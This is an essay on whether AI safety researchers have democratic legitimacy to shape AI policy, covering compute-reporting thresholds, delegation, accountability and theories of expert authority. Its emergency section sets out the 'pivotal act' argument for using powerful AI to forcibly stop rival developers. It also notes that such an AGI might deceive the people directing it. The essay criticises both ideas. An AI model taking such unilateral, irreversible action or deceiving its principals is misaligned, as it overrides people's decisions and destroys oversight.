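# Do AI safety researchers have democratic legitimacy to shape policy? Publishing a proposal and acting on it

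## Influence, authority and democratic legitimacy

AI safety researchers study how to make artificial intelligence systems reliable and controllable, and how to measure the dangers these systems pose. They work in universities, institutes, companies and government bodies, and they also take part in politics, though no electorate chose them to do so. They sign open letters, testify to legislatures, advise ministers and help to write bills and codes of practice, and at some companies they decide what customers may do with the product.

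Critics often object that a small technical circle is making rules for everybody else, while defenders tend to answer that scientists have the same right as anyone to say what they think. The two sides are frequently talking about different acts. Researchers need nobody's permission to publish an idea, but they need a good deal of it to make a rule that others must obey. A range of activities falls between the two, and in these it is hard to tell how much of the decision the researcher has taken over from someone else.

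### One proposal, seven steps

One proposal would require developers by law to report any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, so that the government knows when a company is about to build a very powerful AI model. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and engineers measure its size by counting arithmetic operations. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which would take about two months on 20,000 fully used chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second.

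Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued for using a training compute threshold to trigger reporting and closer scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", though one that is relatively easy to measure. Governments have used such thresholds anyway. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, companies training models above a set threshold had to notify the government before development, report who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and how they protected them, and share the results of tests in which people attack a system to find its faults. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, and imposes heavier duties. President Trump rescinded the American order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional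 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its 2026 successor on advanced models expands oversight on a voluntary basis and does not require licensing.

Suppose a safety researcher thinks of the reporting rule before any government does. Her first step is to publish it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is one such proposal, and includes notice before a frontier training run as one of four groups of duties for companies. Another is the framework that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation released in October 2026, which would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Publishing such a document changes only what some readers believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* calls an expert in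 this position a theoretical authority. Her advice, which the layman "is free to take or not", gives people reasons to believe something, whereas a government's directives give them reasons to act. *Influence* means changing what others decide while leaving them free to decide otherwise, and publishing is the clearest case of it.

Next she campaigns. She gathers signatures, writes to newspapers, visits legislators and perhaps gives money to candidates who like the rule. This is *advocacy*, arguing in public or in private for a particular policy, and a legislator who hears her out can still vote no. But a campaign can combine arguments with offers and threats. An argument has to change the legislator's mind, while a promise of campaign money, or a threat to spend it on an opponent, can move a legislator who remains unconvinced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the term *political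 power* for the ability to get people to do what they do not want to do, by threats and offers.

An official may then ask the researcher for advice. This gives her the official's attention when the decision is being made, which most citizens don't get, and the official may not know enough to check what she says. The official still has the formal authority to decide, can reject her advice, and is the one voters will blame.

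An adviser who says what a rule should achieve can easily move on to drafting its text. The wording of this rule matters a great deal, because it affects whether "training" includes later adjustments to a finished model, for example, or whether two linked runs count as one. Outside experts did draft parts of order 14110, though how much is in dispute. In September 2024 the ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee wrote to Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, demanding an account of its role. The letter is partisan and describes the whole order as a censorship scheme, but it cites more specific reporting by Politico that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on section 4, which contained the reporting duty. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

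Companies also draft legislation. By October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic had shown members of Congress its own bill on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

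The researcher's position changes when she holds a delegated power. Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to define, in consultation with four other senior officials, the technical conditions that made a model reportable (*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025). If the secretary gives that job to the researcher, the threshold she chooses determines which companies must report. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 about 81 models will have passed 10²⁶ operations (90% interval 45 to 148) and about 165 will have passed 10²⁵ (103 to 306). If she instead uses a moving threshold that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16. A company above her threshold must report whether or not it finds her reasoning convincing, so she has *authority*, the right to make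 a decision that binds other people.

She might instead impose the rule inside a company, without going through government. As head of safety at an AI developer, she orders that no large run may start until the company has told the government about it. This too is authority, because the staff must comply, but it is private and limited. Engineers can resign and the board can overrule her. Scharpf (1998) observes in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* that associations outside the state can govern their members only through voluntary compliance or by relying on the state's own laws and enforcement, and a company's internal rule is much the same. It applies only within the company, unless the company is so large, or its product so hard to replace, that outsiders have to accept the rule too.

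Last, she might force the rule on others without permission, for example by breaking into a rival's computers, finding an unreported run, and either sending the records to the government or wrecking the run. Even if she is right about the danger, she has exercised power over people who gave her none, and no official ordered or allowed it. An employee who reports her own company under a whistleblower protection law is in a different position, because the legislature has given her permission.

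### Mandate, delegation and accountability

The researcher at the Commerce Department may know no more than the one who broke into the computers, but she has permission that traces back to voters. A *mandate* is permission to decide, given by voters or by officials who answer to them. *Delegation* is the legal grant of a limited task or power to unelected people. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, opens with the President's claim to act "by the authority vested in me as President by the Constitution". Voters chose the President, the President instructed the secretary, and the secretary appointed the researcher.

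Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, use a chain of authorisation as their test for who may decide on behalf of others. Authorisation can be direct, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirect, as when a directly authorised body delegates. On their account, technology companies have neither. Even a company that faithfully conveyed citizens' concerns would fail the test, because its authority would not come from citizens or from a body they had authorised. Some organisations outside government do have a delegated role. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how states carry out humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal think that civil society bodies, and possibly those whose standing rests on knowledge, could come to hold a similar mandate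 for AI, but only if someone with the right to decide delegated part of that right to them.

This kind of delegation is common. In *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, Moravcsik and Sangiovanni cite Scharpf's point that all advanced industrial democracies delegate constitutional adjudication, central banking, criminal prosecution and technical administration. That nobody elected the researcher at the Commerce Department is therefore not a sufficient objection to her role, since it would also rule out most judges and central bankers.

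In return, democracies normally ask for *accountability*, the duty to explain a decision to someone who can reverse it or remove the person who made it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens divides it into three parts. An actor must explain and justify her conduct to a forum, the forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. A researcher who answers hostile questions at a conference has met the first part and perhaps the second, but the audience cannot dismiss her.

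The reporting rule had a real but thin chain of this kind behind it. One elected official made the rule, and another revoked it on his first day in office. Congress had not enacted it and, as CNA noted, had not passed any federal AI law by October 2026. Bills were pending, including one that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Three states had enacted their own laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

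### A say in the decision, or good results

The word *legitimacy* has two senses. In the descriptive sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) takes from the sociologist Max Weber, a government is legitimate if people believe it has the right to rule. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if its rule is in fact acceptable or justified by some standard. A poll showing that the public trusts scientists more than politicians would measure what people believe, but it would not give any scientist the right to set a reporting threshold.

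*Democratic legitimacy* is normative. A decision has it because the people it binds had an equal say, directly or through people they can remove. Erman and Furendal extend this to everyone the decision affects. The difference is large for the reporting rule, which binds a handful of companies but affects anyone a dangerous model might harm, including people abroad with no vote in American elections. Scharpf noticed the same gap in monetary policy, where the German central bank's interest rates could put people out of work in France.

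Scharpf also supplies the standard way of sorting arguments about legitimacy, based on Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people". A binding decision can be called legitimate because it expresses what the people prefer (an input argument) or because it serves their common interest (an output argument). The input argument for the reporting rule is that an elected president ordered it. The output argument is that it gave the government warning it would otherwise have lacked. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), officials had typically learned of new advanced models only when companies announced them.

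A researcher who says "we should set the threshold, because we will set it well" is making an output argument, which has two problems. First, good results come after the decision, if they come at all. No publicly known model had crossed the general threshold when Trump rescinded the order, so the public had little to judge the threshold by. Second, good policy is only part of what Scharpf means by output legitimacy. He also includes the arrangements that keep power working for the common interest, such as individual rights, independent courts, public debate and office-holders who answer, directly or indirectly, to the electorate.

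In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt adds a third element, "throughput", which concerns how well and how openly officials run the process between input and output. This matters a good deal for drafting, because a secret draft or an undeclared interest can undermine the legitimacy of a rule that a president was fully entitled to sign. However, a good process cannot make a rule legitimate if nobody with a mandate chose it.

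Some theories go further and base the right to rule on knowledge itself. The extreme form is *epistocracy*, rule by those who know most. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring that someone should rule from the fact that they know best the expert/boss fallacy. In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) describes the milder dispute in AI policy, between governance led by experts and governance with public participation, and favours a mixture.

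### Four questions

Four questions are a better guide than job titles to which side of the line an act falls on, because an "adviser" may in practice decide and a "regulator" may only recommend.

*Whose free decision stands between the researcher and the effect?* A decision is free only if the person making it has time, can understand the choice, and has a real alternative. *Who can refuse?* A right to refuse counts for less when using it would end someone's career, or when the only other supplier sells the same thing on the same terms. *Who answers for the result?* A named person should be responsible, and someone should be able to reverse their decision or remove them. *Can the effect be undone?* A legislature can repeal a bad reporting rule, though companies will not get back the money they spent complying. A leaked file, however, cannot be made secret again.

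| Step | Whose free decision comes first? | Who can refuse? | Who answers? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the proposal | Readers', then lawmakers' | Everyone | Whoever adopts it | Yes, by ignoring or rebutting it |
| Campaigning for it | Lawmakers' | Lawmakers, at a price if money is in play | Lawmakers, to voters | Yes, by a later vote |
| Advising officials | The official's | The official | The official | Yes |
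| Drafting the text | Whoever signs or votes | The same people, if they can judge the text | The same people | Yes, by amendment or repeal |
| Holding a delegated power | Nobody's, once she has set the line | No company, short of a court case | She does, to the secretary, who answers to the president | Yes, by her superiors |
| Imposing it in a company | The leadership's | Staff who resign, customers who switch | The leadership, to the board | Yes, by the company |
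| Forcing it on others | Nobody's | Nobody | She alone, if someone catches her | Often not |

The delegated power looks nearly as bad as the break-in on the first two questions. The two cases differ on the third question, and also because her superiors can reverse her decisions when the power is delegated.

### Where publishing and deciding run together

The table assumes that the researcher publishes a proposal, which has no effect unless officials or legislators act on it. Some publications, however, have effects even if no official or legislator acts.

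Model weights are the clearest example. If a researcher posts the weights of a capable model so that others can study it, anyone who downloads them can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Any harm still depends on the downloader's free decision, but the downloader is not accountable to the people who might suffer. Those people had no chance to refuse, and the weights cannot be recalled once they have been copied to thousands of machines. The same is true of a paper with a workable recipe for making a pathogen spread more easily, or of attack code that works against software still in use. In all these cases the researcher can truthfully say "I only published it", but this is not the defence it would be for a policy paper.

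Most AI models can do little harm, and releasing their weights lets outsiders check what companies claim about their products. The danger of a release depends on what a stranger could do with it, and competent people will disagree about that beforehand. If ten groups hold the same dangerous result and nine think it unwise to publish, the tenth can still publish and so decide for everyone. Unlike publication, withholding can be reversed, since a group that withholds a result this year can release it next year. Computer security has a partial remedy, in which researchers tell the software's maker about a flaw and wait before making it public, so that the maker can fix it before an attacker can use it.

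When officials adopt an outside draft word for word, the line between proposing a policy and deciding it blurs. The official who signs formally makes the decision, but if that official had no time, no rival text and no staff who could follow the technical clauses, the drafter made most of it. Identical wording or content does not prove that this happened. The Senate letter emphasizes that order 14110 contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had given in congressional testimony the month before. But that testimony was public, and a president may adopt six ideas because he agrees with them. Better evidence would be what the White House asked for, what it struck out, and whether anyone there could have written the section differently.

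Drafters can also have little power. In 2019 France convened 150 citizens, chosen by lot, to write climate measures. They produced 149 proposals, which the president promised to pass on "without a filter". As Ter-Minassian recounts, the government's 2021 law drew on the proposals but weakened several of the main ones. Officials changed the citizens' text even though the citizens had a presidential promise and a better claim to speak for the public than any research institute has.

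### Who counts as a safety researcher, and who pays them

A technical AI safety researcher, as the term is used here, is someone whose expertise is in making AI systems reliable and controllable or in measuring their dangers, wherever they work. This excludes economists who study AI and jobs, lawyers who draft AI bills, and campaigners who have read the research. People seldom use the term so strictly in public debate. Matheny, whom critics often name, led research organisations, and Ben Buchanan, who helped shape the Biden White House's AI policy, came from a Georgetown University project on cybersecurity and AI. It is not obvious that either man fits the definition. Much of the influence people attribute to safety researchers belongs to policy specialists who share their concerns and, often, their funders.

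A researcher's employer and funder matter a great deal to the four questions, though they are not part of the definition. Erman and Furendal distinguish epistemic authority, which comes from being trusted to judge evidence, from market authority, which comes from a firm's economic weight. A university researcher has mostly epistemic authority. If she moves to a large AI developer, she keeps it and gains some market authority, and an official listening to her may find it hard to tell which one they are responding to. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would have outside evaluators review the developers' models, which a safety researcher could want for purely technical reasons. It would also override some state laws, which matters to a company that must comply with them.

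The influence of funding is less clear. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny, while serving in the White House, brought in Buchanan from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. The centre got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major early investor in Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz argued that such arrangements let advisers shape policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The documents give him some support, since the government reimbursed Georgetown each month for his salary and benefits. The newspaper also acknowledged that donors often back people who already agree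 with them.

RAND's funding calls for the same caution. The Senate letter cites $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave the institute in 2023 for work on AI risk. In October 2023, the month Biden signed the order, one of the grants behind that figure gave RAND $10.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion, according to the funder's record, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. He spent it on a graduate school and a China research centre as well as technology policy. The grants show that a donor can decide, without any say from voters, which experts have the time and staff to help when an official wants a draft. They don't show that a donor dictated any clause of the order.

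## How researchers justify their influence

Researchers who take part in policy usually give one of six reasons: they know more than other people about the danger, they have the same right to speak as anyone, an official asked them, there is an emergency, nobody elected the people who build AI either, or the public agrees with them. Some of these reasons justify much more than others. A reason that fully justifies publishing an open letter may not justify setting the threshold in a reporting rule at all.

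### Expertise

Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, wrote as leading AI scientists and recommended, among other things, that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They offered this as advice. The argument for epistocracy starts from the same premise about knowledge and ends with a right to rule. Estlund breaks it down roughly as follows:

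1. **Truth.** Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on how people reached them.
2. **Knowledge.** A few people know better than the rest which decisions these are.
3. **Authority.** Knowing better entitles those few to rule the rest.
4. **Conclusion.** Those few should therefore rule.

Applied to AI, the argument is that some policies would end in disaster, safety researchers can identify these policies better than senators can, and safety researchers should therefore make AI policy.

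Estlund accepts the first two premises but rejects the third as the expert/boss fallacy. An old argument for the third premise is the analogy with medicine, where nobody would put a life-and-death decision to a vote. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, which knowing the best operation does not supply.

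Estlund wrote in *On Bosses* that there can be legitimate bosses, but "because I know best" is not what makes them legitimate. In his view, a claim to expertise can justify authority only if it is acceptable to people with a wide range of views, including many mistaken ones but not crazy or vicious ones. Under this test, an atheist can veto rule by Catholics even if Catholicism is true, but a man who believes that his race should rule the others has no veto. Estlund conjectures that no division of citizens into those who know and those who don't would pass.

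Estlund gave his reason for the conjecture in a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound. Caplan had argued that voters' beliefs about economics are systematically biased, and he had checked statistically that educated people's better answers did not simply reflect their race, class or sex. Estlund replied that these are only the sources of bias people have learned to look for so far. Education may come with other biases, and a citizen can reasonably suspect this without being able to name them. He thinks this suspicion is enough to make a claim of expertise unacceptable as a justification for ruling.

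Critics suspect that a narrow moral outlook distorts work on AI risk. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, objected that the study of human extinction relied on a single outlook held by a small and unrepresentative group. In passages quoted by freedomandutility (2021), in *Technocracy vs populism*, they granted that an unrepresentative view is not necessarily wrong, but called it "risky to rely exclusively on one unrepresentative approach" when so much is uncertain. The pseudonymous freedomandutility was writing for members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. The writer accused the movement of favouring decisions by experts without having thought about it, and then found that extinction risks make it unusually hard to choose who should decide. The great uncertainty of these risks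 is a reason to consult more kinds of people, while their very high stakes are a reason to listen to whoever knows most.

A commenter called Taymon doubted that any general answer exists. He noted that the public can want incompatible things, citing a poll in which nearly 70% of Americans wanted aggressive action on climate change but only a third would pay an extra $100 a year in tax for it. He preferred to judge each policy separately by asking, for example, whether it tempts the people running it to serve themselves, or whether some other group would have spotted a danger that the experts missed.

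Caplan replied to Estlund in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because there are more of us" is a worse answer to the question than "because I know best". He also suspected that the test was circular, because someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Caplan considers the average American's economic views "at least moderately crazy and vicious". If Estlund counts them as reasonable because they are popular, he assumes the majority authority he was supposed to prove.

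Estlund has a good answer to the first reply because his case for democracy rests partly on its having some tendency to get things right, not on numbers. If only fairness mattered, he argues, a coin flip would do as well as an election, since it gives everyone the same influence, namely none. His model is the jury. A proper trial binds the jailer even when the verdict is wrong, and a vigilante who punishes an acquitted man acts wrongly even if the man was guilty. The verdict has this force partly because evidence, testimony and cross-examination make juries more accurate than chance. On Estlund's account, a legislature that refused to hear anyone who understood AI would weaken its own claim to obedience. Experts would therefore have an important role as witnesses, but their expertise would not entitle them to a vote in the legislature.

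The charge of circularity is harder to answer, and others besides Caplan have made similar charges. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) cites critics who doubt that any principled line separates qualified from disqualified views.

Jason Brennan, another philosopher, avoids the expert/boss objection by arguing from citizens' incompetence, so no expert has to claim a right to rule. Caplan quotes him approvingly in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan agrees that a nutritionist may not force a diet on anyone, even one that would do them good. But when citizens are ignorant or incompetent about politics, he says, "this justifies not granting them political authority over others". Someone still rules after the ignorant lose their votes, though, and those who lost them still have to obey, so they can ask Estlund's question of whoever is left. The principle would also exclude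 more people than its supporters in AI might like. It would apply to a researcher who has never read a statute as well as a senator who cannot say how developers train a model, since each is incompetent in some part of AI policy.

Viehoff's own argument does without a test of reasonable views, and I think it fits AI better than Estlund's.

Viehoff says an expert's orders deserve obedience when they compensate for something a person does badly alone. They fail to do this if the person finds it just as hard to identify the right expert as to judge the matter himself. A citizen who cannot tell whether advanced AI will escape human control cannot easily tell which of two eminent scientists is right about it either. Different citizens would have reason to follow different experts, so no expert would have authority over everyone. Viehoff treats who should hold office as a separate question. The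 researcher at the Commerce Department has authority because of her post, as would anyone who replaced her. Voters and officials may still prefer knowledgeable people when they fill such posts.

Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, gives experts more authority than Estlund or Viehoff does. She agrees that advice is not authority, but she argues that an order can bind people when the person giving it has real expertise, or defers to it, and the order activates a reason they already had. For example, drivers all have reason to keep to the same side of the road, but they cannot act on it until someone says which side. Once an authority tells them to drive on the left, they have a duty to do so, and that duty comes from their own prior reason to coordinate.

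Peter then severely limits the argument. Political questions mix facts that are hard to establish with values that people dispute, so expertise "tends to run out rather quickly". Where people validly contest the experts' claims, authority can't rest on expertise and depends instead on people's accountability to one another through institutions they have agreed to use. She adds that a government also loses legitimacy when it disregards available expertise.

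Knowledge of AI risk plainly isn't robust on the largest question, whether AI will cause human extinction. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the rest gave a lower figure. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and still disagreed widely. Neither has an experiment that would settle the matter, though their disagreement doesn't prove that both are reasonable.

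Researchers have much firmer knowledge of narrower questions, such as whether a particular model produced working attack code in a test or whether a known trick defeats its safeguards. Some technical rules also resemble Peter's traffic case. For example, companies that must report incidents need a common format, and since several would work, an expert body could reasonably pick one. Their expertise doesn't settle whether the law should make companies report at all, or how much expense it may impose on them. Knowledge therefore gives researchers a strong claim to advise, and a fair claim to an office with the power to decide narrow points that a legislature has already framed.

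### The freedom to speak and petition

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that as long as governments did not effectively oversee the companies, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism, to set up an anonymous channel for concerns, and not to retaliate against people who spoke out after other channels had failed.

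The basic argument is that researchers may publish, sign letters and lobby because they are members of the public, and everyone has the right to speak about public affairs and ask the government to act. In the United States, the First Amendment guarantees this right. It doesn't depend on whether a researcher is correct or whether anyone agrees with her. Company lobbyists and people who think AI risk is a hoax have the same right. Officials don't have to answer any of them, let alone grant a private meeting.

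The employees also argued that they knew things the public did not know and could not otherwise find out. This strengthens the case for protecting them when they speak, but it does not affect who should decide once they have spoken.

How freely researchers speak within their field also affects how much weight a legislator should give to their agreement. When *Democratising Risk* came out, Cremer said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. They had argued with colleagues about whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. She called for reforms, including breaking up the large funding bodies, paying for critical work, protecting whistleblowers, and giving more people a say in how grants are made.

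Others in the movement answered that the movement was unusually open to criticism, and asked for more examples of people who had suffered for criticising it. The critics replied that there would be no such examples from researchers who kept quiet for fear of losing a grant. Taymon also thought the critics' announcement of their paper had poisoned the discussion by dwelling on how the field treats dissent and by tying views they disliked to unsavoury ideas. Outsiders will find this dispute hard to settle, but legislators have reason to ask who funds safety researchers when many of them agree.

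Freedomandutility suggested that researchers try to persuade the public first, and officials later or not at all. If experts persuade voters, public and expert opinion converge, and it matters much less which of the two a government follows. Books for general readers take this approach. The method is slow, and a researcher who expects disaster within a few years may feel she doesn't have time for it.

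### Invitation by officials

Ben Buchanan told his critics that he had answered only to the President and senior White House staff. His defense is that he was invited. Voters gave the President a mandate, presidents may choose their own advisers, and this president's staff chose Buchanan. The argument works for advice, since the official still makes the decision. It doesn't justify letting an adviser decide, because an official can delegate only the powers that the law allows, and inviting someone to a meeting doesn't delegate any of them.

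An invitation to testify before a legislature is usually more open than a private request for draft text, which gives opponents no chance to hear the advice or respond to it. When Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei testified on AI before a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, anyone could hear what they recommended, and senators could call witnesses who disagreed.

Whoever issues the invitation also shapes the answer, as physicists found around 2000. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start a new particle collider, and some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The laboratory's director asked a group of physicists to assess the danger, and a second group, at the European laboratory CERN, published its own estimate. Both groups concluded that the experiment was safe. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*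 examined what their numbers meant. The CERN group's main bound, drawn from astronomical evidence, put the chance of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million. With about six billion people alive, that bound is compatible with an expected death toll of

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120.

The physicists also had theoretical reasons to think that the real risk was far smaller, or nil. But they could not determine from their knowledge of particles whether an experiment was worth up to 120 expected deaths. The paper objects that the acceptable level of risk depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists the machine's operators chose to consult, and that these standards might match neither public opinion nor the views of risk specialists.

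The same can happen with AI. An official who already favours a strict rule can invite researchers who favour it, and each can then truthfully claim the other's support. Researchers also work to get invited. Freedomandutility thinks that actively seeking to influence policymakers pushes government towards rule by experts, but that being available when a policymaker wants an expert does not. The distinction is fair, though a researcher whose institute has spent years placing its people near ministers is doing both. An invitation is a stronger justification when the official consults people who disagree and publishes what each of them said.

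### Emergency

In an emergency, people may do things they otherwise may not, as when a passer-by breaks a window to pull a child out of a burning house. Some writers on AI have extended this reasoning much further, to a *pivotal act*, in which a small group uses powerful AI to stop everyone else from building it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, explained why he thinks such an act necessary in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. His argument goes like this:

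1. An AGI built without a solution to the technical problem of controlling it would kill everyone.
2. Within about two years of the leading developer being able to build such a system, several others will be able to do so as well.
3. Agreements among the leading developers only delay this, because computing hardware and knowledge of the methods keep spreading.
4. A safe but weak AI does not help, since it cannot stop a rival from building a dangerous one.
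5. The first group with a controllable AGI must therefore use it for something large enough to stop the rest.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI. He says he does not advocate this. He offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power the job would take, and he expects every real candidate to fall outside the range of current political discussion. He also denies that an act could be too weak to be dangerous but strong enough to work. If one existed, he argues, people could do it now without AGI.

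Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, replied in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He said he had heard the argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious about having AI companies shut down their rivals by force, meaning hacking, destroying hardware, manipulating the public through automated media campaigns, or making threats. He agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that some later project would probably build an unsafe one if the world let it. But he denied that the first group to build AGI therefore has to stop the others itself. He argued that long before AGI, a company will probably have built things that it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

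Critch also thought that merely intending to carry out such a plan does harm. A team with this intention has to recruit people who will accept hostility towards the rest of the world. Its members will distrust their neighbours and, as the team grows, one another. Once they hold a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them. Rivals who learn of the plan, perhaps from staff who leave, will fear for their property and safety, and will race harder. The AGI might be deceiving the people who ordered the attack. In his follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch again discussed the fear a company would create by planning to burn the world's chips.

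He still said humanity should develop non-explosive ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI loose on the internet, but he objected to AI developers planning this themselves. His view is close to Estlund's, since both separate what should be done from who may do it.

The best reply to Critch came from readers who shared his dislike of unilateral action. One commenter wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts expect most of the world's institutions not to care about the danger. If nobody can persuade the United Nations to act, the commenter argued, it is no use telling a worried researcher that the job belongs to the United Nations. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter added. In a comment on Critch's follow-up, Yudkowsky answered that he had named a frightening example to be frank, and that nobody can tell whether another proposal is less frightening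 until its author makes it more specific. Others disputed the premises, arguing that a safe AGI might protect people without anyone having to shut anything down, by speeding up vaccines, deterring attacks or helping rivals reach agreements. A commenter on Critch's first post argued that the act might not even work, because every government on Earth would treat the group as an enemy the next day.

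Even if the commenter is right to be pessimistic about institutions, that does not give anyone a right to act. The passer-by at the burning house has a better case, because anyone in the street can see the fire, the owner would almost certainly agree, the fire brigade has not arrived, and a broken window is cheap to replace. The group with the AGI has only its own forecast, which other experts dispute, and it would be doing irreversible damage against the objections of other people. If a private forecast of catastrophe were enough, every group with a different forecast would have the same right, including one convinced that humanity will perish unless it gets AGI sooner.

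Emergencies justify authority when a legislature has provided for them, for example by letting a health officer close a contaminated well and answer for it afterwards. Researchers who expect an AI emergency can ask for such a law now and offer to help design it. They may also warn people loudly, and those who work at an AI company may refuse to do work they think would be catastrophic, because none of these actions takes a decision away from anyone outside the company.

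### Nobody elected the builders

In November 2025 an interviewer on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI. He answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," and gave this as one of his reasons for supporting regulation.

Researchers outside the companies can argue more forcefully that companies are making choices that may endanger everybody without asking everybody, and that a government that leaves them alone has also chosen a policy. So it seems unfair to demand a mandate from the researchers but not from the companies. This is a good answer to a company that complains about unelected safety experts, but it fails as a claim to power, because one person's lack of permission doesn't give permission to another. If the companies have no right to decide for everyone, somebody who does have that right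 should decide. Like Brennan's argument, this one undermines a claim to authority without establishing who should have that authority instead.

The companies can partly defend themselves by saying that people in a free society may do whatever the law does not forbid, and that customers choose to buy the product. This may justify the risk to customers, but not to bystanders, who never agreed to bear a risk of disaster.

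Builders and safety researchers are often the same people, which weakens the argument further. AI safety advocates helped found three of the leading AI companies. A safety researcher at one of these companies who says that nobody elected the builders is describing her employer, and perhaps herself. She can properly restrain her own company without a public mandate, by arguing against a release or declining to work on it.

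### Public agreement

Campaigners for stricter rules often cite polls in which majorities want AI development to slow down, and infer that an official who adopts their proposal is doing what the people want. The polls give the official a strong reason to listen, but they do not make the campaigners representatives, because campaigners fail Erman and Furendal's test of authorisation just as the companies do.

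People seem to want scientists involved in policy. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people, whose average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some 83% thought scientists should communicate with the public, and 52% thought they should be more involved in making policy. Only 23% opposed scientists advocating specific policies. But the questions were about scientists in general, and a person who wants climate scientists or doctors consulted may feel differently about employees of an AI company. "More involved" could also mean anything from giving evidence to holding a seat on a regulator.

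There is less evidence about AI. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. He also cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with safeguards, but he doesn't give its size or figures. Rose, who works at IBM and used to work on governance at Meta, still wants the public to set values and priorities, through citizens' assemblies and similar methods, and experts to turn the results into workable rules. The trust in independent experts may not extend to the many well-informed safety researchers who work for the industry that respondents trusted less.

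One experiment suggests that scientists can argue for a policy without losing the trust that makes people want them involved, although this may depend on the policy. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher et al., 2017) reports an experiment with 1,235 American adults. Each read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of a finding to support for a particular policy. Readers found him about equally credible in five of the six, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. None of the statements changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

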